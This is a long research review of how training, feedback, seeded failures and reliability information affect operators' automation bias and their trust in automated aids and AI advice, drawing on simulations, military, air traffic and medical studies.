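If an operator starts with a 70% estimate of the AI's accuracy, weighted as 10 cases, a wrong first answer lowers it to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%, while a right one raises it only to 8 ÷ 11, or about 73%. By the tenth trial, the estimate has the weight of 19 cases. If it is still 70%, a wrong answer lowers it by 3.5 points and a right one raises it by 1.5. An operator who rounds ratings to the nearest ten would report no change after either answer, even if they were learning well.

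Rounding is unlikely to explain everything, however. Some participants never changed their rating within any of the three tasks. They had just as much reason to learn as the others, because the average gap between their ratings and the AI's results was just as large. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task. Among the other participants, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

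Biswas and colleagues found no good way to tell in advance who would fail to learn from feedback. Participants' knowledge of AI, their liking for effortful thinking and their general trust in automation did not predict whose ratings would stay flat during a task. The feedback itself mattered more, as people were more likely to change their rating when the AI's result was further from what they had expected.

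Biswas and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on which step fails. If feedback does not change the estimate, they suggest trying other formats, such as running summaries of performance or prompts that make people reflect. If the estimate changes but the person's reliance does not, people may need help turning what they believe into a decision. The 2007 experiment was similar in that it used feedback to improve estimates and scenario training to improve choices. But Biswas and colleagues did not test these remedies, or whether a changed belief led to a changed decision. Their analysis also covers only beliefs about the AI, while an operator has to compare the AI's accuracy with their own.

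### A performance chart alongside AI advice

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a display much like the Army group's error counts, but in a task where people saw the advice before giving their final answer. Each of 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of support as well. For one group of 18, the support was a chart of their own performance and the AI's over time.

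Participants' results before they received any support show why such a chart might be useful. The AI was right on about 77% of the questions, and participants alone were right on about 65%. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy only to about 68%, so they would have done much better by always copying the AI. They made both kinds of mistake. They switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched to the right answer only 42% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

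The chart made participants more engaged, by the researchers' measure (p = 0.009). The evidence that it made them more accurate is weaker (p = 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05), although the abstract lists the chart among the aids that "significantly enhanced" performance. With only 18 people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It could also have exaggerated one, because participants were answering each question for the third time and may have improved just by thinking again. The overall accuracy figure also doesn't show whether people became better at accepting good advice or at rejecting bad advice.

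Participants who saw the AI's confidence and their own for each question improved more clearly (p = 0.004). Chen and colleagues think the performance chart did less for accuracy because it describes past results and leaves users to work out what they mean for the next answer, whereas a confidence rating applies to the question at hand. If so, showing people both records is more likely to help when someone also teaches them how to use the comparison.

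## Does practising with a machine that fails reduce automation bias?

Showing people error counts mainly helps those who neglect a good aid. For people who follow an aid without checking it, trainers can try making it fail during practice. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested such failures most directly. In their experiments, people who had met a failure checked the aid more carefully afterwards than people who had only heard that it could fail. But the benefit covered only the function that had failed, and it is uncertain how long it lasts.

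### The Berlin simulation

Participants in the Berlin experiments supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Its subsystems control oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and they run automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. Depending on the version, it also lists the steps for dealing with the fault, or carries them out once the operator agrees. A repair takes a minute. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to control the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete.

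Operators can check the aid against raw data, such as tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. The screen hides each item until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to confirm. Meanwhile, operators have to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a connection icon whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work.

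In most workplaces, an observer cannot tell whether an operator who agreed with the aid had checked it first. The computer in this simulation logs every click, so the researchers can list the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis and count how many the operator opened.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the group's first experiment, in which 24 people trained with the aid. All were warned that it might fail, but only some received wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. But they did not look at the data more often while the aid was silent. They had learned that the aid could misdiagnose faults but still relied on it to detect them.

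Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse, with missed alarms. They told all 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. Ten faults occurred during training, and for about half of the students the aid missed two of them. The students had to record every fault, and an experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so nobody could remain unaware of the misses.

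A 100-minute test followed. The aid caught the first nine faults, missed the tenth, caught two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. During quiet periods, students who had experienced misses in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second miss, 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group overlooked the fault.

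These percentages come from very few people, apparently 8 of 10 and 2 of 11 at the first miss, but the difference was still too large to attribute to chance. By the second miss, the students who had only heard the warning had almost caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two in training. On this evidence, seeded failures help mainly by ensuring that the operator's first surprise comes in practice, where it does no harm.

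Missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The aid had by then missed four faults for one group and two for the other. Both groups had opened only about 60% of the relevant readings when checking earlier diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because operators can trust one function of a machine and doubt another, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. But it makes training longer. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course has to include failures of every function the aid performs, so training with an aid that raises alarms, names faults and proposes remedies would need at least three kinds of seeded failure.

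### A single early failure

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, exposed a larger group of 88 engineering students to just one failure of the aid, this time a wrong diagnosis. An earlier account, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, reports that the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test before they could take part. They then learned that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

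For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The other half had the same runs without the wrong first diagnosis. The table shows how many students in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
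| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One failure reduced commission errors by more than three quarters, a large effect for such a small change in training. But there were only 11 errors, split nine to two. If the early failure had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the students with the short run. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, three students who had not experienced an earlier failure made the error, compared with two who had. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasted or wore off, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the length of the run.

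The logs of what students checked give better evidence that it did. Over the two-hour session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly. The first group's trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept getting things right, but they went on checking almost everything. A trainer therefore can't judge from operators' stated trust in an aid whether they still check it.

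A rough calculation shows how much extra checking it takes to avoid one error. Suppose that an aid makes 10,000 diagnoses, that 100 of them are wrong and that each takes three readings to confirm. Raising the share of readings opened from 92.0% to 97.4% means opening about 1,600 more. If the share of wrong diagnoses that operators follow falls from 20% to 4.5%, they make about 16 fewer errors, which is about 100 extra readings for each error avoided. Using only the students with the long run, operators avoid four or five errors, at about 360 extra readings each. Either amount of checking seems small for a life-support system. With an aid that is wrong only once in 10,000 diagnoses, avoiding each error would take a hundred times as many readings.

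Seeded failures could also make operators distrust a good aid, as the contrast detector's mistakes did in the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues. The students in those studies could check the detector only against their own glimpse of each photograph, whereas an operator in the Berlin simulation who doubts the aid can open the data to see whether it is right. Seeded failures are therefore probably safer in jobs where operators can check the aid's output than in those where they can only accept or reject it.

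### Looking without taking it in

Some people follow a wrong diagnosis even though they have opened the data that contradict it. In another experiment in the same article, Manzey and colleagues had 42 students work with an aid and 14 without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to check the aid's diagnoses. The difficulty of the fault explains very few of these errors, because 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

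Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

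Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The three students may instead have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit what they had just decided. The timing data from the other experiment make this less likely, since people who notice a contradiction usually pause over it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

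If people can look at a reading without taking it in, a checklist or a click log will overstate how much they check. A trainer could instead ask operators to say what a reading should be if the aid is right before they open it. This would make it harder to look at a number without comparing it with anything, though the Berlin researchers did not test it.

### Telling people to verify

Inattentive checking may also explain why telling people to verify has so little effect. In Skitka's second simulator experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the automated monitor. The experimenters told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned about both kinds of error. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

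Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors. Students who were told only that they must verify followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions on average, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 in the group with the usual briefing. The on-screen prompt had no detectable effect. A prompt that accompanies every instruction doesn't show which one is wrong, so people can easily learn to ignore it. Adding a second crew member had no detectable effect either, although that person's duties included monitoring the same gauges. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

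Skitka's students kept making errors even though each faced 12 failures during the session, perhaps partly because they did not always realise they had made one. In the Berlin simulation, a wrong repair leaves the alarm red and forces the operator to take over by hand. But in a simple flight task, a student who follows the monitor and presses the wrong button may not find out. If that is the explanation, a seeded failure teaches something only when the trainee learns of it, and trainers should reveal every one that a trainee misses.

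### How far the findings conflict

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias and that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Manzey also worked on all the Berlin experiments, and two years after the review he and his colleagues suggested that course designers consider the value of experience with failures.

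These statements can be reconciled fairly easily. If "prevent" means "eliminate", the Berlin results agree with the review, since some students still made errors after encountering failures. Simple practice with an aid that works also differs from practice with one that fails, and probably makes people more complacent. Skitka's training used explanations and instructions, without planned practice on failures, so its weak results are not evidence against seeded failures.

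A more serious challenge comes from an experiment in which 40 people trained for three hours on a complex process-control simulation. Some trained with automation that was always right, and others with automation that was right only half the time. All then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. The reliability of the automation they had trained with made little difference to their performance or complacency. Complacency depended more on how reliable the automation was during the test, and appeared when reliability was high.

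The two sets of results differ on whether people remain careful once the aid starts working well. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study checked more throughout a two-hour session, while the people in this experiment seem to have adjusted to the automation they were using. Differences between the tasks might explain this. The 40 participants here could choose among six levels of automation, so a wary operator could take over more of the work instead of checking. People may also see automation that fails half the time in training as a different machine from one that never fails. The question remains open, and trainers shouldn't assume that one session of seeded failures will keep operators careful through months of reliable service.

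The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis also varied across the Berlin experiments, from about a fifth to three quarters, although the simulations were much the same. The drop from 20% to 4.5% therefore gives little idea of how many errors seeded failures would prevent elsewhere.

### Constant and varying reliability

How failures are spread over time may matter as well as how many there are. In the monitoring experiment mentioned earlier, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran in 1993, students became complacent when the automation's accuracy was constant, whether it was high or low. Other students used automation that alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. They did not become complacent in the same way, and detected far more of the automation's failures.

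The students whose automation stayed at the lower reliability, 56.25%, encountered many failures, so failures alone were not enough to keep them watching. A change in reliability may attract more attention than a steady rate. Students who had stopped watching would also have missed many of the failures that could have warned them.

This gives trainers a reason to vary the timing and number of seeded failures in each session, so that trainees cannot settle into a routine. The evidence is indirect. The students were more watchful while the automation's reliability was changing, but this does not show that people who practise with a changing aid will stay watchful when they return to a steady one.

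The timing of failures could matter too. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, to make the system credible, and the wrong ones then often misled them. The students studied by Manzey and colleagues fared much better, and they met a failure at the very start. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks have little in common and Dratsch's team had no group that saw an early failure.

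### Doctors with AI training

AI can still mislead doctors who have taken a course on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

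Three reviewers, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given flawed recommendations also did worse on first-choice diagnoses, by an adjusted 18.3 points.

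The average understates the gap between the groups in the cases with errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap on those three cases was about 40 points among the doctors who consulted it.

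However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so part of that gap is help that the doctors with flawed advice missed, rather than harm. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and they might have done worse without it. To test seeded failures, researchers would have to give doctors the same course and then randomly assign them to practise with or without deliberate errors added to the model's advice.

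A later trial used the same approach to test a remedy with doctors, though the remedy was a change to the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, with each recommendation, an accuracy score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

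The traffic light may have worked because, unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, it could differ from one recommendation to the next. The trial does not separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. It also does not show whether doctors learned to check more carefully or only shifted their reliance from one model to the other three. If they only shifted their reliance, the benefit would disappear once the traffic light was removed, and doctors would miss an error that all the models shared.

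People may find it hard to learn from an AI's failures if nobody points them out. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students' sense of being influenced did not indicate whether the AI had helped them. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a discussion led by teachers, who can tell students when the AI misled them.

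## Can operators learn where the machine is accurate and where it is not?

Students in the Berlin simulation learned to doubt the one function of the aid that had failed. Training can also be more specific and teach operators which kinds of case an aid gets wrong, such as aircraft that have left their flight plans. People trust the aid less in such cases when a trainer points them out, but the evidence that they then make better decisions is mixed.

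### Trust that depends on the situation

Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues set out a model for this kind of training in *Trust in decision aids* (1997) and developed it in a 1998 paper. They define trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the aid is right, given the features of the situation. For example, a pilot might reasonably estimate that a route planner has a 95% chance of being right over open country and a 70% chance among mountains.

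In their training strategy, which follows from the definition, users learn which features of a situation accompany good advice and which accompany bad advice. They also learn that they can check a recommendation as well as accept or reject it, and that a check has to be worth the time it takes.

A calculation shows what such training could achieve. Suppose an aid is right in 98% of ordinary cases and 80% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Following wrong advice loses 100 units, while a check loses 5 and always finds any error. Over 1,000 cases, an operator who never checks follows 18 wrong recommendations in ordinary cases and 20 in unusual ones, losing 3,800 units. Checking every case loses 5,000. Checking only the unusual cases loses 2,300, with 500 from the checks and 1,800 from the remaining errors.

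### Controllers who knew where a tool was weak

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested a simple version of this idea with air traffic controllers. In a real-time simulation, the controllers used an automated detector to help them find aircraft on conflicting courses. The detector was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. The training consisted of telling one group about this weakness beforehand.

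The trained controllers trusted the detector less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted. They also reported more conflicts, both real and false, but did no better overall. The training had changed their readiness to report a conflict, known as bias in signal detection theory, but not their ability to tell conflicts from safe traffic. That shift could still be worthwhile, because a missed conflict usually does more harm than a false report.

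Oddly, the trained controllers were also more likely to say that they accepted the detector's judgements without question, which was generally the right thing to do. Perhaps learning that it was weak in one situation reassured them about the others. Masalonis found that the untrained controllers' trust in the detector was related to how readily they accepted its judgements, but found no such relationship among the trained ones.

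The controllers received this information but did not see a record of how often they and the detector had each been right in the two kinds of traffic, so the study does not show whether such feedback would have improved their decisions.

Other early results are more encouraging. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, cites experiments in which Dzindolet's group told students when an aid was likely to err. The students' performance improved, although the group later found that explaining an aid's errors can also raise reliance on a poor one. The review also describes Simpson's studies of a naval command system that came with explanations of its reasoning and of how it handled uncertainty. The explanations helped operators predict when the system would be right, and the operators neither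 accepted all its decisions nor questioned every one.

Controllers can also develop selective distrust through their own work with a tool, but this saves effort only if the distrust is correct. In one European trial that Kelly and colleagues describe, a planning tool sometimes led planners to have one aircraft climb in front of another. The plans were safe, but the controllers who had to carry them out did not trust them and watched those aircraft closely. This may have added to their workload, and the trial's report gave mistrust of the tools as one reason the expected capacity gains did not appear.

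### When a soldier's signal gets no answer

An aid's accuracy can depend on the situation even when the device works properly. Combat identification, which means telling friends from enemies and civilians, shows why. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes an aid in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

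Suppose a soldier signals 50 friends and 50 enemies. Enemies never answer, and 2% of friends with transponders fail to. If all the friends have transponders, the soldier can expect 51 unanswered signals, 50 of them to enemies, so silence means an enemy 98% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of the friends are allies without transponders. Those 15 never answer, and neither do 2% of the other 35, for an average of 15.7 silent friends. Silence then means an enemy only 76% of the time. The last row of the table shows what happens when enemies are also rarer.

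| Setting | Silent enemies | Silent friends | Chance that silence means an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends, all with transponders | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| 50 enemies, 50 friends, 30% without transponders | 50 | 15.7 | 76% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends, 30% without transponders | 10 | 28.3 | 26% |

The device has the same failure rate in every row. A soldier who had practised only in the first setting would have learned that silence nearly always means an enemy, and would apply that lesson in settings where it could get allies killed. If attacking a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the soldier should be at least 80% sure that a target is an enemy before attacking. Silence alone justifies that much confidence in the first setting but not in the second.

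### What people did with reliability figures

Bryant summarises three experiments by Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands on how people use such aids. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how ready an ideal decision-maker would be to treat a target as an enemy, given the proportion of enemies, the aid and the payoffs, and compared each participant with that ideal.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal soldier in the table's first setting would overrule an unanswered signal only if the target's appearance was at least 50 times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. In the second setting, a ratio of about three would be enough. A soldier who required a ratio of ten in both would rely on the aid too little in the first and too much in the second. Unlike the ratios that von Felten and colleagues describe, this measure does not require people to know in advance who will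 turn out to be right.

In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but their trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them the true figure. Masalonis's controllers had learned in general terms that their detector would be less reliable in some traffic. A figure shows operators how far to adjust, which a general warning does not. This may help explain the better result in the first experiment, although the tasks were also very different.

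Participants who thought the aid more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. The correlation between believed reliability and reliance was weaker. Bryant infers that belief affects reliance through trust. This is plausible, because if belief affected reliance only through trust, a correlation of 0.5 at each step would produce a correlation of only 0.25 between belief and reliance. But these correlations cannot establish which came first.

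The second experiment varied how the aid was switched on and how it gave its results, to test whether simulated aids that differ from real prototypes give misleading findings. The changes affected trust but generally not reliance. In the third experiment, participants distinguished targets better when a graphic faded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its identification instead of showing them separately.

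With a display like this, soldiers do not have to remember how reliable the aid is in each setting, but someone still has to supply the reliability figure. The rifle device cannot detect allies without transponders, so whoever knows which units are in the area must report whether any are nearby.

People may also copy an aid's bias when they learn about it. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands said that participants who knew about an automatic target detector's bias were "more likely to identify targets in accordance with" that bias. This does not show that they used the information well, because someone who knows that a detector reports too many targets should discount its reports rather than report more targets too. Hollands added that participants detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

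### Choosing the cases to teach

The researchers in these experiments knew where the aid was weak because they had designed it that way, but even the developers of a machine-learning system may not know where it is weak. In 2022 and 2023, Mozannar and colleagues published two methods that use a computer to search for weak spots and select the lessons.

The 2022 method assumes that a person facing a new case thinks of the most similar example they have studied, and relies on the AI if it did well on that example. It also assumes that each example influences only cases within a certain distance of it. The program then searches for a small set of examples that would most improve such a learner's decisions about when to rely on the AI.

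For a learner like this, examples near the boundary of the aid's competence are especially useful. Suppose an aid reads a street scene correctly at dusk and misreads nearly the same scene half an hour later. Together, the two examples show roughly when the aid starts to make errors. A trainee who saw only an error at midnight might conclude that the aid is also inaccurate at dusk.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with online workers who answered questions that required facts from several passages of text. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better. But those workers may already have been more capable or attentive, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups.

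The 2023 method looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, and people practise on examples from it. This training improved accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in pictures of roads, but it was less effective for answering questions. People who received recommendations about when to rely on the AI, but no practice, did worse than those who received neither. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that giving operators a list of the machine's weak spots can replace training.

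A search for weak spots can also turn up false ones. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in every kind of case, and a program examines 200 groups of 30 cases. By chance alone, one or two of those groups will contain at least eight errors, which makes the aid look no more than 73% accurate there. Operators who learned about these groups would start overruling the aid for no good reason. Trainers can avoid this by checking each suspected weak spot against new cases before they teach it.

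### Showing lay users a model's limits

More recent work suggests that describing a model's limits has only a modest effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 UK adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced that score. A reliability score indicated how familiar the image was to the model. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy, and those who estimated best earned a bonus.

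Before they started, participants received one of five introductions. One group saw no examples. A second saw assessments in which the AI was confident, a third saw assessments in which it was not, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment.

The researchers compared participants' ratings with six benchmarks of the AI's performance. The fifth group differed from the group with no examples in how closely its trust ratings matched three of the benchmarks and its accuracy estimates matched four. The researchers call the effect reliable in the abstract but call the differences between these groups inconsistent in the discussion, and "inconsistent" seems the fairer description. It is also unclear how much the warning contributed, because people who saw the same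 mix of examples without it did not differ significantly from those who received it.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular assessments people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 lesions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the benchmarks. The introduction added only about 3%. But most of the benchmarks also changed from set to set, because the AI did better on some sets than on others. The gap would therefore have varied between sets even if every participant had reported 70% trust in everything. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

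Participants' ratings unsurprisingly did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, because they did not learn which assessments were correct. The result therefore provides little evidence about practice with feedback. Participants also made no diagnoses of their own that they could have changed, so the experiment measured only what they said about the AI.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the warning did not identify a recognizable kind of case in which the AI was unreliable. Nobody can tell by looking at a photograph whether rotating it slightly would change the AI's answer, so participants learned that the AI was fragile but not which of the 15 assessments to doubt.

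### Recognising the situation

Learning where the machine is accurate helps operators only if they can tell which kind of case they are facing. With the clear and cluttered scenes described earlier, choosing by scene raises accuracy from 88% to 92%. If operators classify only three quarters of each kind of scene correctly, accuracy rises to 90%. If they classify only half correctly, it stays at 88%.

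Operators can recognise some features much more easily than others. A controller can compare an aircraft's course with its flight plan. A soldier can't see whether a distant figure lacks a transponder, but can find out before a patrol whether allies without transponders are in the area. The lesson for soldiers should therefore be about the area and who is in it.

Expectations can also distort what people recognise. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which of the soldiers they met were hostile. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile soldiers, but they were not significantly better at identifying the truly hostile ones and made slightly more false identifications. A warning that an aid is weak in some situation might likewise make operators more suspicious but no more discerning.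 The extra false conflicts that Masalonis's trained controllers reported fit this explanation.

Stress may make the problem worse. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2008) proposes that training should teach soldiers both identification skills and how to overcome false expectations that arise from anxiety and prolonged operations. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test such training.

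Operators may also apply a lesson too widely. Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which a pump's faulty display reduced people's trust in that pump's controls, even though the controls worked well. The distrust did not spread to similar but independent systems. Trainers who teach that an aid performs poorly in cluttered scenes should therefore include clear scenes where it does well, and check that operators still rely on it there.

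In some work, the cases may be too varied for this approach. According to Kelly and colleagues, Moffa and Stokes found evidence that medical staff had trouble learning to compensate for an expert system's frequent errors because each diagnosis was so different. Learning to compensate is easier in an industrial process with a consistent error.

Before teaching anything about accuracy, trainers can check whether operators can tell the proposed kinds of case apart by asking them to sort unlabelled examples. If operators cannot do this, trainers can redefine the kinds using features that people can see, or have the display flag them. The test cases should arrive in random order and at working speed, since Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that success with neatly separated examples may not carry over to the job.

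## Does feedback on their own accuracy help operators judge when to overrule?

Operators who know where an aid is weak still have to judge how likely they are to be right themselves, often based only on how certain they feel. Feedback on their accuracy can make their confidence more realistic, mainly by reducing overconfidence. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

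### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. An operator who is 90% sure in each of 40 cases but right in only 28 of them (70%) is overconfident by 20 points. If the aid is right in 80% of the same cases, the operator should defer to it when the two disagree, but will overrule it instead. If the answers are yes-or-no and the mistakes are independent, the two will disagree in about 15 of the 40 cases, and the aid will be right in nearly 10 of those.

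Discrimination is being surer when right than when wrong. People can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give the example of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn will be male at 50%. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the estimates are useless for telling boys from girls.

Both skills matter when operators decide whether to overrule an aid. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge 100 cases alone. Each is right in 45 of 50 clear cases and 25 of 50 unclear ones, or 70 in all. The aid is right in 80% of each kind, and all three know this, so they keep their own answer only when they are more than 80% sure.

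| | Confidence in clear cases | Confidence in murky cases | Keeps own answer in | Right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | no cases | 80 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | clear cases | 85 |
| Carla | 99% | 85% | all cases | 70 |

Ana is well calibrated overall but can't tell her good answers from her guesses, so her best option is to follow the aid. Carla can tell her own good answers from her guesses as well as Ben can, but she is too sure of both and gets no benefit from the aid.

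### What calibration training improved

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, participants saw how their stated probabilities compared with their results and discussed this with an experimenter. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. People who learn this quickly have probably learned a simple correction, such as saying 80% where they used to say 95%, which may not suit other tasks.

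Stone and Opel compared feedback on people's own performance with teaching about the task. They asked 84 students who knew little about art history to judge the probability that an artwork came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one group saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of personal advice that emphasized avoiding extreme answers. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. The table shows each group's results on both sets of slides.

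| | Own calibration | Art lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Easy slides: correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |

Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides and made students more accurate, but on the easy slides their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. A course that teaches operators to read radar images better might likewise make them too ready to overrule the aid, unless it also shows them how often they are now right.

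Stone and Opel measured discrimination by how well the stated probabilities separated earlier art from later art. This score rises when people simply learn more about art, so the lecture's benefit does not show that students got better at knowing when to trust themselves. Telling people their discrimination score doesn't seem to help either. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people forecasting football games became better calibrated after feedback on their calibration, but feedback on discrimination produced no improvement.

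*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among business students, who made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. General training also seemed to carry over to football, which is more encouraging than the 1980 result. But the study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students after the fact.

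### Self-assessment and AI advice

None of those studies gave people an aid to follow or overrule. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people two batches of six logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of the six, and answered again. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

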